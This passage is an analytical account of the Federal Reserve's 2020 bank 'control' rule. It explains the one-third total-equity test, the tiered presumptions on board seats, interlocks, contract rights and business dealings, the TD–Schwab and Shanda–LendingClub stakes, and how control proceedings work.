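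The rule's wording would cover many ordinary contracts, so the Code of Federal Regulations exempts several common ones. An investor may have the first chance to buy another holder's shares, a right to join in that holder's sale, or a right to make the holder sell if most shareholders agree to sell. It may also take shares as collateral for a genuine loan or hold a short-term, revocable proxy. In a takeover, the buyer may require the sellers to keep their shares, or to vote for the deal, for a reasonable time until it closes. Agreements to preserve a company's tax status are also exempt.

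A voting trust, which holds shareholders' shares and votes them together, may itself be a "company" under the Act. According to the Federal Reserve staff interpretations in *Frequently Asked Questions about Regulation Y*, it generally is not one if it only holds and votes the shares of a single bank, ends within 25 years, and includes nobody who takes part in a similar arrangement at another bank or business.

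Shares an investor holds as a trustee for other people usually don't count toward the presumptions of control. But if the target is a bank or a bank's holding company, they are excluded only if the trustee lacks sole discretion over how to vote them. According to the same Federal Reserve staff guidance, a co-trustee who needs the other trustees' agreement for every voting decision lacks sole discretion.

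### Total equity

An investor can avoid this counting by buying only nonvoting shares, so the 2020 rule also presumes that any investor with one-third or more of a company's total equity controls it, whatever the investor's voting percentage. The Federal Reserve reasons that a company pays attention to its large shareholders because it may need more money from them, and because an unhappy owner's sale of a big block sends the market a bad signal. It adds that an investor with a large sum at stake has a strong incentive to use whatever influence it has.

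The Board first proposed a stricter limit of 25 percent of total equity for investors with 15 percent or more of the votes. It settled on one-third for all investors, partly for simplicity and partly because it did not think the Act's cap on votes should also apply to nonvoting equity. Some commenters had asked for limits as high as 50 percent for investors with few votes. Others wanted an exception for cases where another shareholder had enough votes to resist the investor.

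This presumption is legally difficult to apply to an investor with no votes. If that investor holds 35 percent of total equity, the regulation presumes control, but the Act presumes no control when an investor holds less than 5 percent of voting securities. Commenters raised this kind of conflict, and the Board kept the provision without answering them directly. The Board could defend it by treating a large equity stake as evidence that overcomes the Act's presumption, but a regulation can't simply reverse a presumption that Congress wrote.

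The calculation uses the target's balance sheet, where shareholders' equity is what remains of the assets after subtracting the debts. For a stock corporation, it works as follows:

1. Find the investor's percentage of the common stock, counting voting and nonvoting common together and adjusting for any differences in economic rights. Multiply it by the equity that does not belong to preferred stock.
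2. For each class of preferred stock, multiply the investor's percentage of the class by the equity that the accounts allocate to it. Preferred classes with the same seniority count as one class.
3. Add these amounts, treating any negative amount as zero, and divide by the company's total shareholders' equity.

The company's accumulated profits and losses go to the common stock, so an investor's percentage can rise when the company loses money. Suppose a company has $100 million of common equity and $100 million of preferred, and an investor holds $50 million of the preferred, or 25 percent of total equity. If the company then loses $60 million, common equity falls to $40 million and total equity to $140 million. The investor's $50 million is now 35.7 percent of the total, which is above one-third, although the investor has gained no shares or rights.

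### The objection from start-up investors

Many commenters objected to the formula because start-ups often lose money for years and outside investors often hold preferred stock. They asked the Board to exclude accumulated losses or to exempt companies during their first several years. Some proposed measuring the investor's fraction of the common stock as if the preferred stock had converted into it.

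The choice of method can greatly change the result. Suppose a bank holding company owns half of a start-up's nonvoting preferred stock, and all the preferred stock together would convert into 40 percent of the start-up's shares. The founders and employees hold the common stock, whose value on the balance sheet has fallen to zero. The investor has 50 percent of total equity under the Board's method but would have 20 percent under the conversion method.

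The Federal Reserve kept the balance-sheet method, calling it effective, well understood and easy to apply. Ease of use doesn't answer the objection, because the founders may have great influence over the company even when the balance sheet shows their shares as worthless. But the Board did relax its proposal, which would have required an investor to recalculate whenever it bought or sold equity. The final rule requires a new calculation only when the investor's equity increases. Losses alone don't require one, and neither does a sale, after which recalculating might have raised the percentage of an investor trying to reduce it.

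So the investor with 35.7 percent in the earlier example does not trigger the presumption as long as it buys nothing more. If it buys another $10 million of new preferred stock, its stake rises to 60/150, or 40 percent, and it does. This is awkward for start-ups, which tend to ask their existing investors for more money when losses have built up.

In September 2020 the Board's staff eased the formula again. A memo from the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell, *Federal Reserve Releases Frequently Asked Questions on Final Rule for Determining "Control"* (2020), quotes the staff's explanation that total shareholders' equity is the sum of every holder's common and preferred equity. No holder's amount can fall below zero, so a deficit in the common stock no longer shrinks the denominator.

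Suppose the company in the example had lost $150 million instead of $60 million. Its common equity would be minus $50 million and its net equity only $50 million. Dividing by net equity would give the investor 50/50, or 100 percent. The staff instead treats the common equity as zero, so the denominator is $100 million and the investor has 50 percent. That is still above one-third, but an investor with $30 million of the preferred would have 30 percent instead of 60. The staff confirmed that an investor with less than one-third of each class should always have less than one-third of total equity. This gives a start-up investor a fairly simple safe limit, though it doesn't help one who needs to take half of a funding round.

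### Debt that works like equity

An investor might also try to stay below one-third by lending part of the money. The 2020 rule lets the Board treat a loan as equity if it is functionally equivalent to equity. Signs include an extremely long maturity, a lower repayment priority than the company's other debts, terms that no ordinary lender would accept, and too little equity in the company when it took out the loan. Another sign is that tax, accounting or bank capital rules treat the loan as equity. The Board can also count other interests as equity, such as a right to a share of the company's profits.

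The principal of the reclassified loan counts toward both the investor's equity and the company's. If an investor holds $50 million of a company's $200 million of equity and has also made a $40 million loan of this kind, its share of total equity is (50 + 40) ÷ (200 + 40), or 37.5 percent. Without the loan, it would be 25 percent.

Commenters found the standard vague and worried that it would discourage common forms of debt. The Federal Reserve replied that a single equity-like feature doesn't automatically turn a loan into equity, and that it expects to reclassify debt only in unusual cases, to prevent evasion. It also provided that stock with a limited term, a fixed return and creditor protections may count as debt. Investors must consult the Federal Reserve Board or its staff first, and the Board expects to allow this rarely.

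### TD Bank and Charles Schwab

In October 2020 the brokerage firm Charles Schwab took over TD Ameritrade, a rival in which Canada's Toronto-Dominion Bank (TD) had a large holding. TD received Schwab shares in exchange for that holding. In its *Schedule 13D* (2020), the disclosure that US securities law requires of large shareholders, TD reported 177,604,934 voting shares, or 9.87 percent of the 1,798,539,740 outstanding. It also had 77,507,055 nonvoting shares, which brought its total to about 13.6 percent of Schwab's common stock.

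The nonvoting shares could become voting shares when TD sold them. If look-through had applied to them, TD's stake would have been 13.6 percent, in the 10 percent tier, where the rule allows fewer business dealings and other ties than below 10 percent. TD's total equity was never close to the limit. TD reported no preferred stock, so it had at most about 13.6 percent, and even the stricter limit under HOLA, the savings institution statute that applies to companies like Schwab, is more than 25 percent of a company's capital.

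A stake so close to 10 percent needs constant attention, partly because TD's percentage could rise even if TD bought no shares. If Schwab had bought back about 4.6 million shares from other holders, TD's stake would have reached 9.9 percent, the cap in the shareholder agreement that Toronto-Dominion Bank describes. The agreement requires TD and Schwab to exchange any voting shares above that cap for nonvoting ones. A second cap limits all of TD's common stock, voting and nonvoting, to 14.9 percent.

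Shares held by TD's other businesses also counted toward its limit, so soon after the merger TD converted 500,000 voting shares into nonvoting ones to let its affiliates keep trading Schwab stock. Five of TD's directors and officers together owned another 132,239 Schwab shares. Under the attribution rule, those shares count as TD's and raise its stake from 9.87 to 9.88 percent.

The Federal Reserve (2020) announced on September 30 that it had approved TD's purchase of more than 5 percent of Schwab's voting shares. Charles Schwab's *Schwab Provides Update on Regulatory Actions Related to Its Acquisition of TD Ameritrade* called the stake a "minority, non-controlling interest". The 2020 rule also took effect on September 30 (ABA Banking Journal, *Fed Issues FAQs on Newly Effective Bank Control Framework Amendments*, 2020).

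TD's later sales fit the exception for nonvoting shares. In August 2022 it sold 28.4 million of them, according to TD Bank Group's *TD Sells 28,400,000 Shares of Schwab Common Stock* (2022). Schwab bought back about 15 million, and a broker-dealer bought the other 13.4 million, which were less than 1 percent of Schwab's stock. The shares converted automatically into voting stock on sale. In February 2025 TD sold its remaining 184,678,738 shares. It sold 165.4 million in a registered offering, and Schwab bought back 19.2 million for $1.5 billion (TD Bank Group, 2025). The shares Schwab bought back were nonvoting, as Charles Schwab (2025) had announced.

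The shareholder agreement's limits on buyers were looser than the regulation's. In a private sale, an ordinary buyer could end up with just under 2.5 percent of Schwab's votes, and certain passive institutions with just under 10 percent. The exception requires each private buyer to receive less than 2 percent of a class unless it already has a majority, so the agreement's limits alone would not have kept TD's nonvoting shares from counting toward its voting percentage.

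### Shanda and LendingClub

Shanda, a private investment group owned mainly by Tianqiao Chen, gave up all its votes in the online lender LendingClub. In early 2020 LendingClub was trying to buy a bank, Radius Bancorp, which would bring LendingClub and its large shareholders under the Act. Shanda's *Schedule 13D* (2020) reports 19,562,881 shares, or 22.0 percent of the total. That stake was below the 25 percent test but well into the highest tier, where even small business dealings between the investor and the company create a presumption of control.

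The shares belonged to a company at the bottom of a chain. Chen owned all of Shanda Media, which owned 70 percent of the next company, and each company below that owned all of the one beneath it. Every company in the chain reported the full 22.0 percent. The bank rules also count the full stake at every level, because a parent controls everything that its subsidiaries control. Under those rules, Shanda Media's stake is 22.0 percent, rather than 70 percent of that, or 15.4 percent.

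Under the exchange agreement, Shanda swapped all its common stock for 195,628 nonvoting preferred shares and $50.2 million in cash. Each preferred share converts into 100 common shares once someone other than Shanda or an affiliate owns it. The deal closed on March 20, 2020, according to LendingClub's *Form 8-K* (2020). Shanda says it agreed to the trade to make it easier for LendingClub to buy the bank. The cash came to about $2.57 for each common share Shanda gave up. This roughly indicates what removing the votes was worth to LendingClub, although some of the cash may have compensated Shanda for holding stock that is harder to sell.

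The exchange brought Shanda's voting stake down to zero only if the preferred stock fell within an exception, already in the Board's 2008 policy statement, for shares that gain votes after a dispersed sale. Without that exception, look-through would have returned Shanda's stake to 22.0 percent. The stock could not convert while Shanda held it, but that meets only half of the exception. The terms also had to limit the kinds of sale that would trigger conversion, because otherwise Shanda could have sold the whole block to one unconnected buyer and so decided who got 22 percent of the votes. The Federal Reserve's *Bank Holding Companies/Savings and Loan Holding Companies/Change in Control* (2020), a list of that year's published letters, includes none on Shanda's exchange or on TD's stake in Schwab, though TD at least needed the Board's formal approval.

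Shanda kept most of its economic interest because the preferred stock was substantially the same as common stock except for voting rights. If LendingClub's accounts valued the preferred at about the same amount as the common it replaced, Shanda still had roughly 22 percent of total equity, well below one-third. But losses charged to the common stock could raise that percentage. If LendingClub lost about 34 percent of its equity, Shanda's stake would be 22/66, or one-third. The losses alone would have no effect under the 2020 rule, but Shanda would have to recalculate if it bought even a few more shares. Shanda's registration agreement with LendingClub expressly covered common stock it might acquire later.

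## How voting stakes combine with board seats, contract rights and business dealings

The 2020 rule sorts investors into tiers that begin at 5, 10 and 15 percent of any class of the target's voting securities. The higher the tier, the fewer other ties an investor may have with the target before the Board presumes control. If Shanda had kept its 22 percent of LendingClub's votes, a contract between them worth 2 percent of LendingClub's annual revenues would have been enough for the Board to presume control. For TD, which had 9.87 percent of Schwab's votes, the threshold was 10 percent of Schwab's annual revenues.

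The table shows what creates a presumption of control in each tier under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Rebuttable presumptions of control of a company* (2021). The Code's *Control proceedings*, as in force in February 2026, had the same tiers.

| Tie between investor and target | 5% to under 10% of votes | 10% to under 15% | 15% to under 25% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investor's representatives on the board of directors | 25% of seats or more | 25% or more | 25% or more |
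| Representatives able to make or block major decisions | Any such power | Any such power | Any such power |
| Representatives on a committee that can bind the target | No presumption | More than 25% of the committee | More than 25% |
| Running candidates against management's | No presumption | If they and existing representatives would fill 25% of seats or more | Same |
| Representative as chair of the board of directors | No presumption | No presumption | Yes |
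| Investor's employee or director as the target's chief executive | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Investor's employees or directors as the target's senior managers | Two or more | Two or more | One or more |
| Limiting contractual right | Any | Any | Any |
| Business dealings, as a share of the target's annual revenues or expenses | 10% or more | 5% or more | 2% or more |
| Dealings that are not on market terms | No presumption | Any | Any |

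An investor is presumed to control a bank if it meets any one of the conditions listed. For example, an investor with 6 percent of the votes and no directors is presumed to control the bank if it supplies a tenth of the bank's revenue. The one-third limit on total equity applies to voting stakes of any size, including those below 5 percent, as do separate presumptions for management contracts and consolidated accounts.

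The limits apply to whole corporate groups. If an investor owns shares in a bank holding company and the investor's subsidiary sells software to the holding company's bank, the sale counts. The Federal Reserve rejected a request to look only at dealings between the two parent companies, because a subsidiary generally follows its parent's directions. A joint venture that is a subsidiary of both the investor and the holding company is treated as the investor's subsidiary, so the holding company's purchases from it count as purchases from the investor. One passage in the Federal Reserve's explanation describes the opposite result, which is hard to reconcile with the regulation's wording.

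### Seats on the board of directors

The board of directors sets a company's strategy and major policies, and electing its members is one of shareholders' most important votes. The Act's director-election test requires a majority of the seats, but the Federal Reserve considered a quarter generally enough for a controlling influence if the investor also has a material share of the votes.

The presumption begins at exactly 25 percent of board seats, so the size of the board matters. An investor in any of the three tiers can have two representatives on a board of nine without triggering the presumption, but only one on a board of eight, where two would be exactly 25 percent. On a board of four, the investor can't have any.

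Before 2020, the Board often allowed an investor with more than 10 percent of the votes only one or two representatives, however large the board of directors was. The new limit allows more on large boards, such as four representatives on a board of 17. Patagonia's three of the 15 seats at Pima would also have been under the limit. Commenters generally liked the change. They also preferred a flat limit to one that would fall as the investor's voting stake rose. Under the flat limit, an investor with 24.9 percent of the votes can have as many directors as one with 5 percent.

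The Federal Reserve Board can presume that an investor controls a company even if the investor's representatives hold less than a quarter of the seats on its board of directors. Suppose a nine-member board of directors needs an 80 percent vote, or eight votes, to approve a merger or a new line of business. Two directors acting together can block either. If both represent an investor with 5 percent of the votes, the Federal Reserve Board presumes that the investor has control.

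Some board committees can also bind a company without a vote of the full board. A committee that can approve large loans, for example, has nearly the same power over those loans as the full board. The Federal Reserve therefore presumes that an investor with at least 10 percent of the votes controls the company if it holds more than a quarter of the seats on such a committee. Exactly a quarter is allowed, so the investor can hold one seat of four but not one of three. Some commenters wanted the limit raised to half, but the Federal Reserve kept it at a quarter to match the limit for the full board. It also confirmed that the limit doesn't apply to committees that can only give advice.

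An investor with 15 percent or more can't have its representative chair the board of directors, because the chair is a leader of the company and may set the agenda for meetings. Commenters argued that publicly traded companies should be treated differently because they have stricter governance standards, and that independent directors could restrain the chair. The Federal Reserve answered that such distinctions would complicate the rule, and that a company's public status or proportion of independent directors can change without any action by the investor. This is a fair answer for an investor that needs to know its position in advance, but it doesn't explain why the restriction starts at 15 percent.

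An investor with 10 percent or more is also presumed to have control if it seeks a quarter of the board seats in a contested election, counting any it already holds. An investor with one director on a board of 12 would reach that threshold by proposing two more against management's candidates. The presumption arises when it proposes them, whether or not they win. Under today's rule, Cavendes would have been presumed to control Florida National if it had run candidates for a quarter of the seats, whereas in 1982 its fights with management counted in its favor.

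### Who counts as the investor's director

All these limits depend on which directors belong to the investor. Under the Federal Reserve's final rule, a director representative is anyone who represents the investor's interests by serving on the target's board of directors. The rule says this generally includes:

- the investor's current officers, employees and directors;
- people who held one of those positions in the past two years;
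- anyone the investor nominated or proposed as a director of the target.

The 2019 proposal also covered the investor's agents and the immediate families of its agents, employees and directors. Commenters pointed out that a large employer would have trouble checking whether a target's director was related to any of its staff, and that the proposal did not define "agent". The Federal Reserve dropped both categories.

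Commenters also worried that an investor would become responsible for a director merely by suggesting a name to the target's nominating committee. The final rule didn't fully settle this, because its list of representatives still includes a director the investor "proposed". But the list describes people who "generally would be considered" representatives, so an investor can argue that someone it suggested is independent. An investor that wants certainty can ask the Board's staff. Under the general definition, an outside lawyer who takes the investor's instructions could also count as its representative without fitting any of the examples.

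A nonvoting observer does not count toward an investor's board seats, so an investor that has used up its quarter of the seats can still send someone to the meetings. This exclusion is fairly generous, because an observer can hear the discussion and perhaps press the investor's case.

### Shared managers

A company's directors may meet only a few times a year, while its officers run it every day. The Federal Reserve says officers carry out the directors' policies, make the smaller policy decisions this requires, and often make influential recommendations on the big ones. An investor whose employee is also an officer of the company has a direct way to influence its management. A person who holds positions at both companies is called an interlock.

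An investor with at least 5 percent of a company's votes is presumed to control it if the investor's employees and directors include the company's chief executive or two or more of its senior managers. From 15 percent, one shared senior manager is enough. For example, if a bank's chief financial officer also sits on the investor's board, this presumption applies when the investor holds 15 percent of the bank's votes, but not when it holds 14.9 percent.

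A senior manager, for this purpose, is anyone, whatever their title, who takes part in major policymaking at the target, or has the authority to, other than as a director. A "special adviser" who helps set the bank's lending policy would count, but a "vice president" who runs one branch probably would not. Any number of junior employees can work at both companies. Commenters found the definition unclear and asked for a definite list of positions. Some also wanted larger companies to be allowed more interlocks. The Federal Reserve made no change, but it acknowledged that the definition "is not precise" and said it would consider clarifying it after more experience.

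The rule has a two-year lookback for directors but not for managers. If an investor's executive resigns on Friday and becomes the target's chief executive on Monday, there is no interlock, because the presumption covers only the investor's current employees and directors. If the new chief executive also joins the target's board, as chief executives often do, that person generally counts as the investor's director representative for two years.

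### Contract rights that limit the target's decisions

An investor can also influence a target through a contract, without winning a vote or placing its own people at the company. A limiting contractual right lets the investor significantly restrict the target's discretion over operational and policy decisions. An investor with at least 5 percent of the votes and one such right is presumed to control the target.

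The Federal Reserve's final rule lists examples of rights that generally are limiting and rights that generally are not. Some of them deal with similar subjects:

| Subject | Generally limiting | Generally not limiting |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of business | A ban on entering new ones or closing existing ones | A duty to obey the law |
| New securities | A veto over shares or debt that rank below the investor's | A veto over securities that rank above the investor's |
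| Mergers and sales | A veto over merging, or over selling subsidiaries or assets | A duty to keep the company in existence |
| Contact with management | Influence over hiring, firing or paying a senior manager | Reasonable periodic consultation, and notice of important events |
| Tax status | A veto over changes in it | A duty to take reasonable steps to preserve it |

The list of limiting rights also covers decisions about spending, dividends, public offerings, the choice of auditor and changes to the company's bylaws. A financial target can count too. For example, a bank may have to change its lending if an investor's contract requires it to keep nonperforming loans below 2 percent of all loans.

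Most of the permitted rights protect the value of what the investor already owns or entitle it to information about the company. A veto over issuing securities that rank above its own lets the investor prevent others from gaining a right to be paid before it. A veto over issuing lower-ranking securities does not protect the investor in this way, but it lets the investor stop the company from raising money for a plan it dislikes.

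Many commenters said that the list of limiting rights included standard investor protections and that the general definition was too vague. They objected to much of the list, including the entries on new debt, mergers, asset sales and financial ratios. Some wanted the presumption to start at 10 percent of the votes or be dropped. The Federal Reserve kept both lists and the 5 percent threshold. It argued that limiting rights let an investor with few votes effectively control important decisions, or at least influence them much more than its votes alone would allow.

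### The same covenant with and without shares

Suppose a bank lends money to a manufacturer under a contract with two covenants, which are promises the borrower makes to the lender. The manufacturer may not enter a new line of business without the bank's consent, and its debts may not exceed twice its equity. If the bank owns no shares, these covenants create no presumption of control. If it then buys 5 percent of the manufacturer's votes, the shares and covenants together create a presumption that the bank controls the company.

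The Federal Reserve says that covenants are a normal part of lending and commercial contracts, and that it generally becomes concerned when the holder also has a material share of the votes. A lender without shares can use a covenant to stop a manufacturer from opening a new factory, but it cannot vote on who runs the company. A lender that is also a large shareholder can block the factory and then help elect directors who prefer a different plan. It may also have different interests, because it gains if the company takes the direction it favors, whereas a lender without shares mainly wants to be repaid.

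Commenters pointed out that a bank could no longer make an ordinary loan to a company if the bank's affiliate had invested in it. Some proposed an exception for covenants on market terms in loans with several lenders, if the investor had less than 15 percent of the votes. The Federal Reserve replied that a covenant gives its holder the same influence whether or not it is part of a standard loan agreement.

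A loan covenant can restrict a company just as much when the lender owns no shares, so the exemption for such lenders needs a practical justification. Without the exemption, the Board might have to presume that banks control many of their ordinary borrowers, which would make the definition useless. The 5 percent voting threshold keeps most lending out of the presumption, but it also excludes a lender that dominates a struggling company through its loan contract alone.

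The presumption creates a problem for bank holding companies that invest in start-ups. The Act limits the businesses they can control, so they may want a promise that the start-up will stay out of forbidden ones. But a ban on new activities is generally a limiting right. The Federal Reserve suggested that the contract could instead give the investor a reasonable, non-punitive way to reduce its stake if the start-up enters a forbidden business, which leaves the start-up free to decide whether to enter it.

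Investors commonly hold a veto as a group. The holders of one class of preferred stock, for example, may have to agree before any of them can use it. An investor with a tenth of the class then has little power over the veto, while one with nine-tenths can effectively decide alone whether to use it. Commenters argued that an investor should not be presumed to have control if it can't exercise the right alone. The Federal Reserve left this question unresolved too, to avoid "undue complexity" in the final rule, and investors must ask the Board's staff.

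The one firm exception is for takeovers. A buyer that has agreed to merge with a target, or to make a controlling investment in it, may require the target to run its business as usual until the deal closes, provided the parties reasonably expect the deal to close within a year.

### Business dealings

A large customer or supplier can put pressure on a company by threatening to stop doing business with it. The Federal Reserve has long regarded such dealings as a possible means of control, and under the 2020 rule the amount of business that triggers a presumption of control falls as the investor's share of the votes rises. For a bank with $200 million in annual revenues, the presumption begins at $20 million of business from an investor with 5 percent of the votes, $10 million from one with 10 percent, and $4 million from one with 15 percent. When the investor sells to the bank, the same thresholds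 of 10, 5 and 2 percent apply to the bank's expenses instead of its revenues.

The 2019 proposal also measured the dealings against the investor's own revenues and expenses. Suppose a software firm with $10 million in revenue holds 5 percent of a bank with $200 million in annual expenses, and earns $1.5 million a year from it. The proposal would have presumed control because the contract provides 15 percent of the firm's revenue. That gives the firm a reason to want influence over the bank, but the contract is only 0.75 percent of the bank's expenses, so the bank could easily do without the firm. Commenters argued that a relationship gives the investor influence only if it matters to the target. The Federal Reserve agreed and dropped the comparison with the investor's finances from the final rule.

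Many commenters also thought the percentages were much too low. At least one suggested presuming control only at 50, 33 and 25 percent of revenues and expenses in the three tiers, instead of 10, 5 and 2. Others wanted no presumption for investors with less than 15 percent of the votes. A few proposed dropping the numbers and presuming control only when an investor threatened to end or change the relationship in order to get its way. The Federal Reserve kept the original percentages, which it considered reasonable and generally consistent with its past practice.

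Business dealings on nonmarket terms can separately trigger a presumption of control, with no minimum amount. If an investor with 12 percent of a bank sells it $100,000 of office furniture for $150,000, the Board can presume control, even though the sum is trivial to the bank. The reason is that an investor who can get such terms probably already has significant influence.

### How the dealings are measured

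The percentages are based on the target's consolidated income statement for the previous financial year, so the interest on a loan counts but the principal does not. Revenue means gross income before expenses. If an investor lends a target $50 million at 6 percent, the target pays $3 million a year in interest. For a target with $60 million in total annual expenses, that interest is 5 percent of expenses, which is enough for a presumption of control if the investor has 10 percent of the votes.

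Commenters asked the Federal Reserve to exclude ordinary loans and deposits, referral fees, and services the target could easily buy elsewhere. Some wanted to average the figures over two or three years, or to measure them only when the investor bought its shares. The Federal Reserve refused all these requests, saying that exclusions would make the rule much more complex. It also declined to give investors a grace period after crossing a limit, because it thought annual figures already smoothed out enough day-to-day variation.

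These choices are hardest on start-ups. A financial technology company might have $2 million in revenue and $12 million in expenses. A bank holding company with 10 percent of its votes would be presumed to control it after buying $100,000 of its services in a year, which is 5 percent of its revenue. The holding company could sell the start-up nearly $600,000 of services before reaching the 5 percent limit on expenses. Commenters had proposed measuring a start-up's revenue over a longer period, or ignoring its business dealings during its first several years.

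The Federal Reserve answered with the same argument about complexity. That argument is weak here, because a rule could ignore dealings below, say, $250,000 a year without becoming much harder to apply. But a better reason to reject an exemption for a company's first years is that a start-up with one large customer probably depends on that customer more than it ever will again. If the customer also owns 10 percent of the votes, the founders will find it hard to refuse its requests.

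### Suppliers that are hard to replace

Some commenters asked the Federal Reserve to count only the target's revenues, not its expenses. They said large payments to a supplier generally don't give it power over the customer, but acknowledged an exception for suppliers the customer can't easily replace. The Federal Reserve kept expenses in the test for every supplier.

Suppose two investors each have 12 percent of a bank with $100 million in annual expenses. One is an advertising agency that charges the bank $6 million a year. The other charges $1 million a year for the software that keeps the bank's customer accounts. The bank could hire another agency within weeks, but replacing the software might take years, and the bank can't operate without it. The presumption of control begins at $5 million, so it applies to the agency but not to the software company, which has far more power over the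 bank.

The Federal Reserve addressed this problem in a footnote, where it said it may still raise concerns about business relationships of "special qualitative significance", such as those that are difficult to replace and necessary for core functions. The footnote sets no percentage and creates no presumption, so the Board would have to show a controlling influence from the facts of the case. It also doesn't define which functions are core or how long a replacement must take, so the software company in the example can't tell from the rule whether the Board would find control.

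The advertising agency might also be able to contest a presumption of control by pointing to competitors ready to replace its business with the target. The presumptions do not account for such competitors, but Shearman & Sterling's *Federal Reserve Board Adopts Final Control Regulation* (2020) suggests that this and some other facts the Board left out may still matter in particular cases.

### One investor at four sizes

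Alder, a hypothetical payments company, wants to invest in a bank with nine directors and $150 million in annual expenses. The bank has one class of voting shares, and Alder will buy no other equity.

If Alder held 4.9 percent of the votes, none of the presumptions in the table would apply, and the Act would presume that Alder lacked control. This would be true even if Alder had four of the nine directors, including the chair, its executives served as the bank's chief executive and chief financial officer, and it had a contractual veto over new lines of business. Alder could also process the bank's payments for $30 million a year, at above-market prices, without changing the result. Alder would be unwise to rely on the Act's presumption, because the Board can still find a controlling influence from the facts, and an agreement that lets Alder run the bank would create a presumption of control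 at any voting stake.

To reach 9.9 percent, Alder must give up the veto and two of its four directors. The shared chief executive must leave one of the two companies, and the processing contract must fall below $15 million, which is 10 percent of the bank's expenses. Alder can keep the chair, the shared chief financial officer and the high prices. If it stays within these limits, the 2020 rule gives it a presumption of noncontrol, which is available to investors with less than 10 percent of every voting class.

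At 14.9 percent Alder no longer has that presumption. It must charge market prices, and the contract must be worth less than $7.5 million a year. If one of its directors sits on a three-member committee that approves large loans, that director must leave the committee or it must grow to four members. Alder also can't run even one candidate against management's, because, counting its two existing directors, it would be seeking three of the nine board seats.

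With a 24.9 percent voting stake, the investor keeps its two directors but loses the chair and the shared chief financial officer, and the contract must fall below $3 million.

If Alder raises its stake from 9.9 to 24.9 percent, it loses about $12 million a year in sales to the bank. An investor that mainly wants the bank as a customer will probably stop at the smaller stake, but one that mainly wants a return on its shares loses little by buying more.

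At the largest stake, Alder may be just below several limits at once, with 24.9 percent of the votes, 22 percent of the directors and a contract worth 1.9 percent of expenses. It triggers no presumption, because each tie is tested separately against the voting stake. But an investor with 5 percent of the votes, no directors and no business with the bank is generally presumed to control it if the investor can veto the bank's choice of auditor. That investor seems unlikely to have more influence than Alder. The Federal Reserve Board can still find control by considering all of Alder's ties together, but it says it generally doesn't expect to do so when no presumption applies.

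### What the Board chose not to presume from

The Federal Reserve had historically raised concerns when an investor with 10 percent or more threatened to sell its shares unless the company did what it wanted. It decided not to turn this into a presumption of control, because unhappy shareholders should be able to leave and the possibility that they will leave disciplines managers. That decision fits awkwardly with the presumption that an investor with a third of a company's total equity controls it, which rests partly on the company's fear that a large shareholder might sell and applies even if the investor has made no threat.

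Investors can also ask other shareholders for their votes on particular issues, which previously raised control concerns if the investor held 10 percent or more of the votes. An investor with 12 percent can now campaign against a merger or for a new executive pay policy without creating a presumption of control, as long as it doesn't also run candidates for a quarter or more of the board. Many commenters supported this change.

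The Federal Reserve had asked whether it should presume control when an investor in a company uses the equity method of accounting, under which it records its share of the company's profits and losses in its own accounts. Commenters objected that in practice this would lower the threshold for control to 20 percent of the votes. The Federal Reserve dropped the idea. It agreed that equity-method accounting indicates a substantial relationship, but didn't think the method was linked closely enough to a controlling influence.

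The presumptions also don't generally take account of the other shareholders. An investor with 10 percent faces the same limits whether the rest of the shares belong to thousands of small holders or to one family with 60 percent. Commenters wanted an exemption, or at least higher limits, when someone else had a majority or a very large stake. The Federal Reserve accepted that an investor's influence may vary with the target's other owners. It rejected the exemption because it would complicate the rule, because the Act allows more than one company to control the same target, and because an investor could trigger a presumption without doing anything if a large shareholder sold out. Shearman & Sterling thought that a larger shareholder might still be relevant in a particular case. The investor would have to argue this after the presumption had already arisen.

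### Evidence or past practice

The 5 and 25 percent voting thresholds come from the Act. The Federal Reserve also used 25 percent for board seats, and then for committees and contested elections so that the limits would match. The Act doesn't contain the 10 and 15 percent voting tiers or the 10, 5 and 2 percent limits on business dealings.

For these limits, the Federal Reserve relied mainly on its experience and its earlier decisions. It presented no data on how often investors with a given stake in a company and a given amount of business with it had changed the company's decisions. It also did not explain why the limit for an investor with a 15 percent voting stake should be 2 percent of revenues instead of 1 or 4. It most likely chose 2 percent because the figure was already familiar from the old passivity commitments.

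Publishing the limits answered Quarles's complaint that investors could hardly find out what they were, but it did not show that the limits were set at the right level.

Law firms also judged the new limits mainly against the old ones. White & Case's *Federal Reserve Finalizes Rule Updating Controlling Influence Framework* (2020) gives clients a chart shaded to distinguish limits the Board relaxed from those it tightened or left alone. Simpson Thacher (2020) concluded that the rule mostly codified current practice, with some loosening on directors and on other ties for investors below 15 percent. Sullivan & Cromwell's *Federal Reserve Final Rule for Determining "Control"* (2020) reports that the Board changed the tiers in only two ways between the proposal and the final rule. It dropped the investor's own revenues and expenses from the test for business dealings, and it set a single limit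 for total equity. The public comments therefore had little effect on the numerical limits, and commenters won the change on business dealings only by showing that part of the test measured the wrong thing.

Good evidence would have been hard to collect. Investors had spent decades keeping their business with banks small to satisfy the Board's staff, so there can't have been many noncontrolling investors who held 20 percent of a bank's votes and whose business supplied a tenth of its revenue. The Board could have looked at industries without such limits, where large shareholders are often also large customers or suppliers. It could also have compared its own past cases to see which investors had changed a bank's policies. Without such work, the general principle that more votes should mean fewer other ties has decent support, but the exact percentages have very little.

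## How a control question is decided, and how control ends

The Board still has to find a controlling influence before an investor that crosses one of the tiered limits becomes a bank holding company. The presumptions have legal force only in the proceeding that leads to that finding.

### A proceeding, step by step

Suppose Alder, the hypothetical payments company, holds 12 percent of the bank's votes and charges it $9 million a year for processing payments. That is 6 percent of the bank's $150 million in expenses, and the presumption begins at 5 percent. Under the Code of Federal Regulations, a proceeding would go as follows:

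1. The Board may send Alder a preliminary determination of control, with a statement of the facts behind it. The Board has "sole discretion" over this step, so a rival shareholder can ask for a determination but can't force one.
2. Alder has 30 calendar days to answer, or longer if the Board agrees. It can accept the determination and submit a plan to end its control promptly, perhaps by cutting the contract below $7.5 million. It can accept it and apply for approval to keep control. Or it can contest it, and ask for a hearing if it wants one.
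3. If Alder contests the determination and asks for a hearing, the Board must order a hearing or another suitable proceeding if material facts are in dispute.
4. The Board issues a final order. If it finds that Alder has the power to exercise a controlling influence, it may direct Alder to end the relationship or to apply for approval.

If Alder misses the deadline, it loses the right to present more information or ask for a hearing. Commenters wanted more time, but the Federal Reserve thought 30 days was generally enough and in line with its other procedures.

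The hearing follows the Federal Rules of Evidence, under which the party facing a presumption must produce evidence to rebut it, but the burden of persuasion does not shift. Alder might show that three competitors would process the payments at the same price, and that the bank has twice rejected its advice. The Board would then have to weigh that evidence, but this protects Alder less than it would in court, because the Board both brings the case and decides it.

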